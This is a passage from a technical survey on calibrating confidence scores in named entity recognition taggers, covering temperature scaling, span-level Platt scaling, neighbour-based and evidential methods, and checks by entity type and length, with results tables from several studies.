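*What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) evaluates two models on about 3.6 million pairs of span and entity type in each of eight validation sets. Their ECE was 0.05 and 0.015 points, but their mean probabilities on the true entities were only 0.38 and 0.57. Those probabilities don't by themselves prove that the models were miscalibrated, since a calibrated model can be unsure about a real name, but the ECE can't show whether they were calibrated on entities, because millions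 of easy non-entities dominate it.

Dawkins and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Region-dependent temperature scaling for certainty calibration and application to class-imbalanced token classification*, propose a different measure, region-balanced error, which gives equal weight to every confidence bin with at least 40 predictions and leaves out the rest. They argue that the gap between 99.9% confidence and 99.8% accuracy makes no practical difference, but the gap between 79% and 71% does, because people decide whether to check an answer in that middle range. In their two made-up examples, ECE is 1.6 points both times, but the region-balanced error is 1.6 points in one and 11.5 in the other, where the middle bins are badly miscalibrated.

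They also let the temperature depend on the unscaled confidence h:

T(h) = 1 + mh

The idea came from fitting T separately in 14 confidence bands of the OntoNotes validation data, where the best T rose from about 1 at low confidence to about 1.3 at the top. The user doesn't need to repeat that, because a formula gives the slope from the ordinary fitted temperature T₀:

m = (T₀ − 0.9) / 0.89

As with a single T, the predicted labels stay the same.

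Dawkins and Nejadgholi tested this on six datasets with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives both errors in points, calculated over all tokens, including O.

| Data | ECE, plain | ECE, one T | ECE, T(h) | Balanced, plain | Balanced, one T | Balanced, T(h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OntoNotes | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 9.33 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Social media | 4.28 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 9.88 | 5.78 | 3.55 |
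| 66 fine-grained types | 2.29 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 5.33 | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Gene names | 1.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7.09 | 4.15 | 2.78 |
| Telephone model on all of OntoNotes | 3.27 | 2.19 | 1.80 | 9.68 | 7.82 | 4.11 |
| Broadcast-news model on telephone | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 5.73 | 5.96 | 4.02 |

The region-dependent temperature had the lowest region-balanced error on all six, 15% to 47% below ordinary scaling. ECE fell on four and rose slightly on two. Part of this gain may come simply from giving confident tokens a higher temperature. The formula for m assumes that 90% of tokens have a confidence near 0.99 and ignores what the other 10% contribute to T₀, which makes m too large. On OntoNotes, where T₀ was 1.28, every token with a confidence above 0.66 gets a temperature higher than T₀, up to about 1.42. Even a model that needed no correction (T₀ = 1) would get a T of 1.11 on its most confident tokens.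 A test against a single temperature of 1.42 would show how much of the gain comes from letting T vary.

The same results suggest that O tokens are not the main obstacle. Ordinary temperature scaling, with a single temperature, reduced ECE on all six datasets and region-balanced error on five. The fitted T₀ ranged from 1.09 to 1.39, so the O tokens were not keeping T at 1 as in the example.

Dawkins and Nejadgholi also tried weighted temperature scaling, which weights the loss by class when fitting T. This comes closest to testing directly whether O tokens spoil the fit, but it isn't a clean test, because the weights fit T to a mixture of labels that doesn't occur in real text. Compared with ordinary scaling, it lowered region-balanced error on three datasets and raised it on the other three, doubling it on social media from 5.8 points to 11.6. It raised ECE on five of the six.

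Neither the new measure nor the new method would solve the problem in the example. Both groups of tokens share the top bin, so with ten bins the region-balanced error is also 0.28 points. T(h) depends on confidence, not on the label, so with T₀ = 0.98 it raises the temperature of both groups to about 1.09 and leaves the entity tokens almost 9 points overconfident.

Giving O less weight during training is another common response to imbalance, but it biases the probabilities. If O tokens get a fraction w of their normal weight, the model learns entity odds that are too high by a factor of 1/w. With w = 0.1, that adds a constant 2.3 to the log-odds, which T can't remove. For a model trained this way in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026), correcting for the weight and refitting the calibration cut ECE on entities from 33 points to 23, with little change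 in F1.

You can check a tagger for this problem by splitting the held-out tokens into those it labelled O and those it gave an entity label, then computing ECE and fitting T for each group. If the two temperatures are very different, a single T fitted to all tokens is a compromise. The split has to use the predicted label because, among tokens that truly belong to an entity, every O prediction is wrong whatever its confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated tagger would look overconfident there.

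### Fitting on tokens, scoring names

In their augmentation study, Hashimoto and colleagues fitted T to the loss on single tokens but measured calibration on whole names, using the product of the token probabilities. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) also fits T on tokens and evaluates a BERT tagger on names, but uses the mean of the token probabilities. Neither the product nor the mean is guaranteed to give a calibrated confidence for the name, even if T calibrates every token perfectly.

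For example, suppose all names have two tokens, each with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 85%. The product is 0.95² = 0.9025. How many names are right depends on the correlation ρ between errors on the two tokens:

P(both right) = 0.85² + ρ × 0.85 × 0.15

Scaling that calibrates the tokens perfectly lowers the confidence in each to 0.85, and the product for a two-token name to 0.7225. The table shows the confidence in names minus the accuracy on names, in percentage points.

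| Correlation ρ | Names right | Before scaling | After scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72.25% | +18.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78.63% | +11.63 | −6.38 |
| 1 | 85.00% | +5.25 | −12.75 |

If the token errors are independent, multiplying the token confidences increases the overconfidence from 10 points on tokens to 18 on names, and scaling removes all of it. If the errors always occur together, the product is too low once the tokens are calibrated. At a correlation of 0.5, scaling removes all of the calibration error on tokens but less than half of it on names. Above about 0.7, scaling makes the names worse calibrated than before.

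Errors within a name probably occur together. A tagger that mistakes a university for a place will usually get the type wrong on every token. The product of the token confidences is then too low, and the gap grows with the length of the name. Five calibrated tokens at 0.85 have a product of 0.44, but up to 85% of such names could be right. The mean used in the financial study would be 0.85 for the two-token names after scaling, which is correct only if the errors always coincide and is otherwise too high.

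Jagannatha and Yu, who calibrate whole names, give an example from a cricket report where the correct name is "Such", a player. Their BERT tagger scored "off-spinner Such" at 0.90 and "Such" alone at 0.89. Each score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. At most one of the names can be right, so two scores that add up to 1.79 can't both be calibrated probabilities. Even after recalibration on names, the scores were 0.863 and 0.866.

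The mismatch can't be the only cause of poor calibration. Zhu and Li's model gives each span a single probability rather than multiplying token probabilities, yet before smoothing its ECE was still 6.3 points on OntoNotes. Fitting a temperature to span probabilities helps such models. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026), it cut the ECE of GLiNER, a family of small span-scoring models, from 45 points to 28 on one news dataset. The study didn't compare this with a temperature fitted on tokens, so it doesn't show how much the choice of unit matters.

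One-token names are a useful control because their confidence does not require multiplying token probabilities. If they are well calibrated after scaling and longer names are not, the problem is how the token probabilities are combined. Underconfidence on longer names suggests that token errors are correlated, while overconfidence at every length means that the tokens in names are still overconfident. A more direct test is to fit a second temperature on whether each predicted name is right and compare the two temperatures on the same names.

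### Labels and boundaries

Uniform label smoothing treats all wrong labels alike. With 37 labels and ε = 0.1, the wrong ones share 0.097 of the target probability. In "University of Paris", the plausible mistakes on "Paris" are to start a new place name or to label it O. Those two labels share 0.005, and the other 0.092 goes to labels for dates, sums of money and other types that no annotator would choose. Smoothing also gives the correct label the same target of 0.903 on an easy O token that the tagger gets right 99.8% of the time and on an entity token that it gets right 85% of the time.

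Zhu and Li's boundary smoothing instead spreads some of the correct span's probability over neighbouring spans, because it can be unclear whether a person's name starts at "Mr." or includes "Jr.". In the same model, ordinary label smoothing lowered F1 from 93.48 to between 93.26 and 93.43 on CoNLL-2003, depending on ε, and from 86.56 to as low as 85.65 on ACE 2005, which has many names inside other names. Zhu and Li reported only F1 for this comparison, so the results don't show whether ordinary smoothing calibrates worse than boundary smoothing. In Reich and colleagues' German tagger, ordinary smoothing cut balanced ECE by 38%, although it ignored the structure of the labels.

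A conditional random field (CRF) accounts for that structure by scoring neighbouring labels jointly. Reich and colleagues trained taggers with and without one on both languages of CoNLL-2003. The table gives balanced ECE in points.

| Tagger | English, single | English, average of nine | German, single | German, average of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate labels | 5.52 | 3.02 | 8.54 | 4.34 |
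| CRF | 4.61 | 2.22 | 6.05 | 4.31 |

The single CRF tagger was better calibrated in both languages, by 16% in English and 29% in German, though its F1 was about 1 point lower. It also had an extra recurrent layer, so the CRF may not account for all of the improvement in calibration.

Averaging the models token by token helped taggers with and without a CRF. In English it helped the CRF taggers slightly more, but in German it cut their error by only 29%, compared with half for the ordinary taggers. Reich and colleagues suspect that the CRF's probabilities don't average well at the token level. They point out that a single tagger trained to imitate a CRF ensemble could do better than the ensemble. With three German models, balanced ECE was 3.9 points for the single tagger and 5.0 for the ensemble.

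Monte Carlo dropout averages in the same way, so it can mark a name that no single pass marked. Suppose one pass gives "Mr." a probability of 0.9 of belonging to the name and "Jr." a probability of 0.3, and a second pass does the reverse. The first pass marks "Mr. John Doe" and the second marks "John Doe Jr.". Both averages are 0.6, so the combined answer is "Mr. John Doe Jr.", though its confidence will be low. Such conflicts should be rarer with dropout than with separately trained models, because dropout passes differ less, but none of this evidence isolates the effect on dropout.

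How much entity structure matters depends on the mistakes a tagger makes. Sorting the names it gets wrong on held-out data into wrong boundaries, wrong types and text that isn't a name shows which kind of error is most common. If most errors are at the boundaries, spreading probability evenly over types is unlikely to help much. With Monte Carlo dropout, counting the averaged predictions that match no individual pass shows whether averaging token by token is causing problems.

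### Thin training data

Data augmentation did not improve calibration in distant genres, and Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training data there. They rely on *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a study of 504 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image, Xiong and colleagues measured the average distance between its internal vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours. They then compared accuracy on images from sparse and dense regions, matched by confidence. About 80% of the models were less accurate in the sparse regions. The difference was generally larger for transformers than for convolutional networks, and temperature scaling hardly changed it.

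Overfitting is a likely reason. In one analysis, accuracy in sparse regions was 32 points higher on training images than on validation images, but only 0.6 points higher in dense regions. A single T cannot fix this because it gives the same confidence to rare and common cases that have the same logits.

Names ought to suffer from this more than whole texts, because new ones appear all the time, but Xiong and colleagues did not test names. The best evidence comes from the nearest-neighbour study by Hashimoto and colleagues. One version of their method multiplies a token's logits by

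W = (α/K) Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ)

where dₖ is the distance to the k-th of the K = 32 nearest training tokens, and the user fits α and τ on validation data. If τ is very large, W equals α for every token, which is ordinary temperature scaling with T = 1/α. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to measuring what the distances add. For sentiment and inference, the method uses one vector per text. The table gives ECE in points.

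| Test data | One temperature | With distances | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 4.10 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Yelp (outside) | 5.10 | 2.23 | 56% |
| MNLI | 2.73 | 1.28 | 53% |
| SNLI (outside) | 3.92 | 2.12 | 46% |
| Names, broadcast news | 5.34 | 3.37 | 37% |
| Names, newswire (outside) | 12.76 | 8.78 | 31% |
| Names, telephone (outside) | 19.69 | 14.61 | 26% |

On names, the distances removed 2 points in the training genre, 4 on newswire and 5 on telephone conversations. This fits the idea that sparse data does more harm in distant domains. But the distances also helped on whole texts, and by a larger proportion, so sparse data is not a problem only for names. The 8.8 and 14.6 points that remain outside the training genre must have other causes, unless distance between vectors is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a name is. The rows may also come from separately trained models.

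The number of training sentences is a poor guide to how scarce entity examples are. In the augmentation study, the telephone genre had 11,162 training sentences and broadcast news had 10,683, yet the telephone model's ECE on its own genre was almost three times as high. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that telephone data is not scarce. However, Dawkins and Nejadgholi point out that it is overwhelmingly O tokens and that its names are mostly people and places, so a tagger trained on it gets few examples of the other types. When they tested such a tagger on all of OntoNotes, temperature scaling removed only a fifth of the region-balanced error, even though they fitted T on validation data from OntoNotes itself.

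The simplest check is to split the predicted names in held-out data by whether they occur in the training data, then compare confidence with accuracy in each group after scaling. A finer check groups names by distance to their nearest training tokens. Xiong and colleagues define an error measure that bins predictions by both confidence and proximity, so that underconfidence on common cases can't cancel overconfidence on rare ones.

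### Differences in the experiments

Part of the gap may come from how people train and score taggers. This explanation is based on comparing studies, especially the two in which Hashimoto and colleagues got different gains from temperature scaling on the same genre.

Early stopping can reduce overconfidence before any calibration. Zhu and Li trained for 50 epochs and found that the development loss began to rise after about ten, while F1 continued to improve. Stopping when the loss stops falling avoids much of the overconfidence, but stopping on F1 may not, and the augmentation study doesn't state which measure it used. Early stopping could explain a small gain from scaling if it left the tagger nearly calibrated, but the study's tagger had an ECE of 11.5 points on names. If its fitted T was close to 1, a conflict between O and entity tokens or between tokens and names is a better explanation.

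The effect of the optimiser is harder to judge because none of these studies compares optimisers with everything else fixed. The search for T may also explain some of the differences. Dawkins and Nejadgholi used 50 epochs of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and if T had not converged by then, that would also help explain why their higher temperatures did better.

The choice of bins affects ECE mainly after temperature scaling. If a tagger is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is the same whatever the bins. Scaling leaves a mixture of overconfident and underconfident predictions, whose errors cancel in wide bins but not in narrow ones, so the measured gain depends on the bins.

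Narrow bins also add noise to ECE, especially for names, because a test set has far fewer names than tokens. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tagger predicts 300 names, all with confidences near 0.8, and ten bins hold 30 each. The accuracy in a bin has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 7.3 points. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, so ECE would be about 5.8 points despite perfect calibration. With 3,000 names, it would be 1.8 points. The financial study treats differences in ECE on test sets of about 300 sentences as qualitative because of this instability.

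Users can estimate this floor for their own test set by simulating a perfectly calibrated tagger. The simulation keeps the real tagger's confidences, randomly marks each name right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes ECE. The average over a few hundred repetitions estimates the floor. If the real ECE after scaling is no higher, the test set is too small to show any further gain. Scoring the same saved predictions with several bin widths, and repeating the fine-tuning with a few random seeds, shows how much of an apparent gain depends on those choices.

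## Calibrating entity confidence directly

A temperature fitted on tokens can leave the confidence in whole entities wrong, so when entity confidences have to be reliable, the correction should be fitted on entities. Each predicted entity becomes one binary example, with the tagger's score and a label for whether the prediction was correct. The method needs a few hundred labelled examples and works with any tagger that scores its entities.

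### Naming the event

Jagannatha and Yu build on a framework that Kuleshov and Liang published in 2015 for models with structured outputs, such as label sequences. For each text x, with correct output y, the user lists the events of interest, each of them a set E of possible outputs. A forecaster F, which is a function that gives each event a confidence, is perfectly calibrated if

P(y ∈ E | F(x, E) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

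The list of candidates has to be short enough to score but should still contain most of the correct answers. For names, Jagannatha and Yu list those that appear in the model's few most probable labellings of the sentence.

In entity recognition, confidence usually means the probability that the annotators marked exactly this span with exactly this type. Some applications, such as a redaction tool, may only need the probability that a span overlaps a person's name. Suppose a tagger predicts 200 names, of which 144 match exactly and another 30 have the right type but a wrong boundary. Calibrated confidence should average 0.72 for an exact match and 0.87 for an overlap, so one score can't serve both purposes.

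Overlapping entity types cause the same problem. CALON, the model in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, scores each candidate span against the requested types and a null class meaning "no entity". If the user asks for both "person" and "politician", a senator's name might get 0.48 for each type and 0.04 for the null class. The span is then an entity with probability 0.96, but the predicted type has a probability of only 0.48. CALON uses the total of 0.96 to decide whether to extract the span. Showing users the 0.48 instead would make a safe answer look about as likely to be wrong as right.

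### Collecting the cases

Once the event is settled, the user collects predicted names from labelled text.

1. Choose text that the tagger did not train on, from the source where the tagger will work. The 300 CoNLL-2003 sentences in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* contain 655 names, so 200 names take roughly 100 sentences of newswire.
2. Run the tagger exactly as it will run in use, with the same cutoff, the same decoding rule and the same number of dropout passes.
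3. For every predicted name, record the score and whether the span and type are both right. Record the type, length, document and source too, for the checks at the end.
4. Divide the cases by document into one part for fitting and one for testing. The same name often recurs within a document, so a random division by name would put copies of it in both parts.

With too few cases for two parts, the user can divide the documents into five groups, fit on four, score the fifth and rotate.

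Labels written by language models can distort the fitted temperature. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, a panel of three language models labelled 93 news articles, and people then corrected the labels. The people kept 98.7% of the panel's names unchanged but added 143 that it had missed. Scoring against the uncorrected labels lowered the F1 of three small recognition models by 0.03 to 0.04, because some names they had correctly found were counted as mistakes. A temperature fitted to such labels would be too high, and correct names would get too little confidence.

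### The simplest fit

The simplest correction divides the log-odds of each name's score p by a temperature:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)), q = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T))

Suppose the held-out text yields 200 names, all with a score of 0.90, and 144 are right, an accuracy of 0.72. The log-odds are ln 9 = 2.197 for 0.90 and 0.944 for 0.72, so the temperature is 2.197 / 0.944 = 2.33, and every such name now gets a confidence of 0.72. When the scores vary, the user finds the T that minimises the NLL of the right-or-wrong labels, with the same one-dimensional search as for token logits.

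The accuracy estimate has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200) = 3.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 66% to 78%. Temperatures between 1.72 and 3.36 are compatible with the data. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many names.

Because q rises with p, this fit never changes how names rank by confidence, unlike a token temperature. It also never moves a score of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero. If names at 0.90 are right 72% of the time and names at 0.50 only 30% of the time, no T can fit both groups. Platt scaling, which is a logistic regression on the log-odds, adds an intercept:

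q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

In this example b = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 and a = (0.944 + 0.847) / 2.197 = 0.82, which calibrates both groups. Fitting the second parameter requires names with a range of scores, so it is a poor choice when nearly all names score 0.99.

### Span temperatures for untuned GLiNER models

*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, from July 2026, applied a temperature of this kind to three GLiNER models with 166, 209 and 460 million parameters, none of them fine-tuned for the test data. It tested them on the CoNLL sentences, the 93 news articles and 300 sentences from WNUT-17, a set of noisy online text. The table gives ECE in points before and after scaling.

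| Model | CoNLL-2003 | WNUT-17 | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiNER-small | 24 → 11 | 36 → 19 | 38 → 23 |
| GLiNER-medium | 27 → 10 | 47 → 18 | 45 → 28 |
| GLiNER-large | 25 → 9 | 35 → 13 | 29 → 17 |

Scaling removed between 38% and 64% of the error. The paper describes separate validation and test data for choosing a confidence cutoff, but not for fitting the temperature. If the same names were used for fitting and testing, the errors after scaling are too low. The bias should be small, because a single parameter can fit little beyond the random error in accuracy, which has a standard error of about 2 points for 500 names.

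The remaining 9 to 28 points are therefore a real failure of the single temperature. This is probably partly because temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged. If the models returned only spans scoring above 0.5, GLiNER's usual cutoff, every scaled confidence also stays above 0.5, even where most answers are wrong. GLiNER-medium does seem to return many wrong names with low scores, since raising the cutoff lifted its F1 on WNUT-17 from 0.45 to 0.59. The obvious next step would be to add an intercept.

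The ranking was better than the calibration. A correct name scored higher than an incorrect one in 76% to 86% of pairs, and temperature scaling doesn't change that figure. The models were used as downloaded. A tagger fine-tuned on similar text usually starts with much less calibration error, so temperature scaling has less to correct and should leave less error behind.

### Undoing a known training bias

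If the developers gave O tokens or empty spans less weight in training, they should correct the resulting bias in the odds before fitting anything. The correction needs no labelled data. CALON's training gave empty spans a weight ω of 0.1, so the correction adds ln(1/ω) = 2.30 to the null logit.

For a span with one requested type and a type logit 2 points above the null logit, the uncorrected probability is 0.88. The correction lowers the margin from 2 to −0.30 and the probability to 0.42, so an extraction that looked safe was more likely wrong than right.

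The bias matters only when the scores are read as probabilities. Correcting it barely changes F1, which goes from 61.5 to 61.2 on average over 15 datasets, because the extraction cutoff already compensated for it. The uncorrected model, at a temperature of 1.219, extracted spans with a total entity probability of at least 0.88. With one requested type, that cutoff corresponds to 0.53 after the correction.

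The correction lowered CALON's average ECE by 6 points and refitting the temperature lowered it by another 4, taking it from 33 points to 23. All the fitted settings came from validation data for the training sources, while the 15 test datasets came from other sources. Even on the validation data, the correction alone still left ECE at 16 points, down from 25. The results come from a single training run.

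### Predicting correctness from several features

A single score can't show that long names are less reliable than short ones, or that the dropout passes disagreed. Jagannatha and Yu train a separate model to predict whether each name is right, using gradient-boosted decision trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it). They fine-tune the tagger first, then reuse the validation data to train the predictor. For each name it receives:

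- the mean over ten dropout passes of the name's probability, normalised for length by taking the l-th root for a name of l tokens
- the 10th and 90th percentiles of that probability across the passes
- the number of tokens in the name
- the rank of the labelling that contains the name, from most probable to third most probable

Names from the three most probable labellings are included because the best one alone leaves out some correct names. The table gives ECE in points for BERT on CoNLL-2003 and for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, on the MADE 1.0 health records.

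| Correction | CoNLL-2003 | MADE 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.68 | 5.59 |
| Platt scaling on the mean score | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Trees on the mean score | 2.29 | 3.07 |
| Trees, with spread and length | 2.24 | 2.92 |
| Platt scaling, names from three labellings | 16.64 | 2.14 |
| Trees, all features, names from three labellings | 1.91 | 2.12 |

On CoNLL-2003, the full predictor was no better than Platt scaling, given standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.12 over five runs. On the health records, it nearly halved the error that Platt scaling left, but Platt scaling did just as well once it had the extra names. The trees are worth building mainly when Platt scaling fails a check by length or type and there are thousands of held-out names to train them on.

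The 16.64 shows that the choice of names to fit on matters. Jagannatha and Yu suggest that names from lower-ranked labellings have scores similar to those from the best one. Many of these extra names are wrong, so a predictor that isn't given the rank lowers its confidence in all names, including those the system will return.

Jagannatha and Yu also used the predictor to choose names. They rescored every name in the three labellings and kept those with confidence above 0.5, which raised F1 from 89.45 to 89.78 on CoNLL-2003 and from 84.01 to 84.34 on the health records.

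Calibration loses much of its benefit when the text comes from a new source. Jagannatha and Yu tested this on a question-answering task in which the model marks the answer in a clinical record. A model trained and calibrated on one collection of records had an ECE of 18.7 points on another before correction, 15.2 after Platt scaling and 11.7 with the best predictor. Within each collection, the best predictors reached 2 points or less. Adding a language model's measure of how unusual the text was didn't help. Refitting on labelled data from the new collection seemed to close the gap, but the confidences then clustered nearer the average.

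### Scaling by neighbouring training tokens

The distance-based multiplier that Hashimoto and colleagues apply to each token's logits is only part of their full method, which also counts how many of the K nearest training tokens carry the label that the tagger predicted. The full multiplier is

W = (α/K) Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ) + λ(S/K + b)

where dₖ is the distance to the k-th neighbour and S is the number of neighbours with the predicted label. The user fits α, τ, λ and b by minimising the loss on validation data. Every logit of a token gets the same multiplier, so the predicted labels stay the same.

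Suppose α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and the average of exp(−dₖ/τ) is 0.6, so the distance term is 0.30. If all 32 neighbours have the predicted label, the label term is 0.55 and W is 0.85. If only 8 do, the label term is 0.175 and W is 0.475. With a logit margin of 4 between two labels, the confidence is 0.97 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, although the distance term is the same in both.

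The table gives results for a tagger trained on broadcast news, with ECE in points and E-AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test genre | Measure | Plain | Distances only | Distances and labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast news | ECE | 7.79 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| | E-AURC | 21.90 | 17.63 | 20.14 |
| Newswire | ECE | 17.05 | 8.78 | 7.50 |
| | E-AURC | 81.49 | 70.10 | 74.27 |
| Telephone | ECE | 21.20 | 14.61 | 14.15 |
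| | E-AURC | 76.05 | 65.41 | 71.81 |

Counting the labels of neighbouring examples improves calibration but makes confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that a correct but rare label often has neighbours with other labels, which pushes its confidence below that of some wrong answers. Distances alone therefore work better for selective prediction. Fitting a name-level correction to the distance-based confidence could then reduce the remaining calibration error without changing the ranking, though they did not test this.

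The method took 5.0 seconds on the broadcast-news test set, twice as long as the plain tagger but far less than Density Aware Calibration, which had a similar ECE in all three genres. Approximating the neighbour search cut this to 2.9 seconds, with an ECE of 2.14. The approximate search found only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours, so roughly similar tokens seem to work almost as well as the closest ones.

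The main drawback is storage. A vector of 768 numbers at four bytes each takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million training tokens take about 3 gigabytes before compression. Neighbour scaling suits a team that still has its training data and expects unfamiliar text. The team still needs local labels, as the 14 points on telephone conversations show.

### Training the tagger to report missing evidence

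Evidential training changes the tagger itself, as do data augmentation and distilling an ensemble into one model, so it is an option only for people who can fine-tune again. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *E-NER*, replace the softmax with a function that turns each label's output into a non-negative amount of evidence e. For C labels the probabilities and the uncertainty u are

p_c = (e_c + 1) / S, u = C / S, with S = Σ_c (e_c + 1)

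Three cases with three labels show what u adds.

| Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 0, 0 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the model has plenty of evidence for two competing labels, and in the last row it has no evidence for any label. A single forward pass gives both numbers, so repeated dropout passes are unnecessary.

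The standard evidential loss has a classification term and a penalty on evidence for wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues change it in two ways for entity recognition. They multiply the classification term by 1 − e_y/S, where y is the true label, so an easy O token with strong evidence counts less than a doubtful name. They also add −λ ln u for every token the model gets wrong, which pushes the model toward low evidence on those tokens. λ starts small and rises to 1 by the end of training, so the model learns the labels first.

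The experiments covered models that label tokens, models that classify spans, and models that generate the positions and types of the names as a sequence. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Data | Softmax | Standard evidential loss | E-NER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token labels | CoNLL-2003 | 8.45 | 7.55 | 7.39 |
| | OntoNotes | 10.53 | 8.38 | 6.03 |
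| Spans | CoNLL-2003 | 6.73 | 4.81 | 4.14 |
| | OntoNotes | 6.09 | 4.74 | 4.34 |
| Sequence | CoNLL-2003 | 3.24 | 3.22 | 2.25 |
| | OntoNotes | 3.75 | 3.29 | 3.28 |

F1 rose slightly in all six cases. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong predictions from the span model, ECE rose from 4.1 to 5.8 points on CoNLL-2003 and from 4.3 to 5.1 on OntoNotes. Removing the weighting changed ECE by less than half a point, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain over the standard evidential loss.

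In the nearest-neighbour study, Hashimoto and colleagues found no such gain. They used a different encoder and only one genre of OntoNotes, and it is unclear which difference explains the result. Zhang and colleagues did not compare E-NER with temperature scaling, which is far easier to apply. On this evidence, it is hard to justify retraining a model only to improve its calibration.

The stronger evidence for evidential training comes from unfamiliar names. When the token model was trained on one source and tested on another, its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 under E-NER and 0.67 under softmax. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also report that u works better than confidence in most cases. But they test u on an easier task, separating wrong answers on unfamiliar names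 from right answers on familiar ones, so the figures aren't comparable.

### Adding a second model to choose what to review

When the aim is to send the riskiest sentences to a person, a second tagger can improve the ranking without changing any answers. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, averages the word probabilities of the tagger in use, called the primary, with those of a partner model. The system still returns the primary's labels. A sentence's risk depends on its least certain word:

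risk = 1 − min_w ( p̄(ŷ_w) − max_{y ≠ ŷ_w} p̄(y) )

Here p̄ is the averaged probability and ŷ_w is the label the primary gave to word w. Suppose the primary gives a word probabilities of 0.60 for O and 0.40 for B-PER, and the partner gives it 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are 0.35 for O and 0.65 for B-PER. The gap between the top two averages is 0.30, which is wider than the primary's own gap of 0.20 and would make the sentence look safer. Subtracting the B-PER average from the average for O, the label the system will return, gives −0.30 and a risk of 1.30. Measuring from the returned label improved the ranking in 94% of 576 pairings.

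Kotte's rule is to pair the primary with the partner model that is most often right on the sentences the primary gets wrong. Across eight types of tagger and three datasets, the rule captured 82% of the gain from the best possible partner. Choosing by F1 captured 69%, no better than a random pick. A second copy of the primary trained with another random seed was the worst choice, at 46%. The rule needs about 100 labelled errors, which means 1,000 labelled sentences if the primary gets a tenth of them wrong. Kotte fixed the rule and three criteria for success before choosing a fourth dataset, where the rule met all three.

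For fine-tuned decoders, a separately trained model of another type reduced E-AURC by 16.3%, and a second copy of the primary model reduced it by 13.4%. Extra scores from the primary model itself, such as Monte Carlo dropout, reduced it by at most 8.0%.

The practical gain is modest. On MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests, adding a second copy of the XLM-R encoder avoided 5.5 wrong outputs per 1,000 requests when the system answered only the 80% of requests it was most confident about. Adding a Gemma decoder avoided 7.4 but cut throughput to about a quarter. On CoNLL-2003, replacing XLM-R with the more accurate Gemma avoided 12.2, so it makes sense to look for a better primary model before adding a second one. The method ranks whole sentences by risk, so anyone who needs a probability for each name still has to fit one.

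### Acceptance checks

The fitted confidences must then be calibrated on the test split within each group of names. If the confidences pᵢ in a group are calibrated and the names are independent, the expected number of correct names is Σpᵢ, with a variance of Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For 50 organisation names at 0.80, the expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A count of 36 is within ordinary variation, but 31 is more than three standard deviations low.

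A model can have an overall ECE of zero and still be overconfident on organisations and underconfident on persons. With 18 entity types, there is a 60% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% range even if all are perfectly calibrated, so a limit of three standard deviations is more sensible than two. A type that fails this check and has a couple of hundred held-out names can get its own intercept. Types with fewer names are better merged with similar ones.

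Groups of one, two, and three or more tokens are adequate for checking calibration by name length. If calibration fails in any of these groups, the score combines token probabilities badly, and adding length as an input to the logistic regression fixes this.

Each source of text needs its own labelled sample, because error varies by domain. After the null-class correction, CALON's error was 13 points on biomedical abstracts and 56 on legal documents containing personal information. Average confidence cannot replace labels. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, GLiNER-small's mean confidence in a document correlated with its F1 on that document (0.30 on CoNLL-2003 and 0.46 on WNUT-17) but not with the share of names absent from the training data (0.07 and −0.05).

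Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, so the user should also compute E-AURC or AUROC. Precision among, say, the most confident 80% of names is a more direct measure, and *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* reports it alongside AUROC. Applying the same increasing function to every name's confidence can't change the ranking, but separate fits for each type, decision trees and neighbour scaling all can, so the user should compare the ranking before and after calibration.

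Names in the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so the standard deviations above are too small. Resampling whole documents with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing each gap gives a more accurate interval.

### Names the tagger missed

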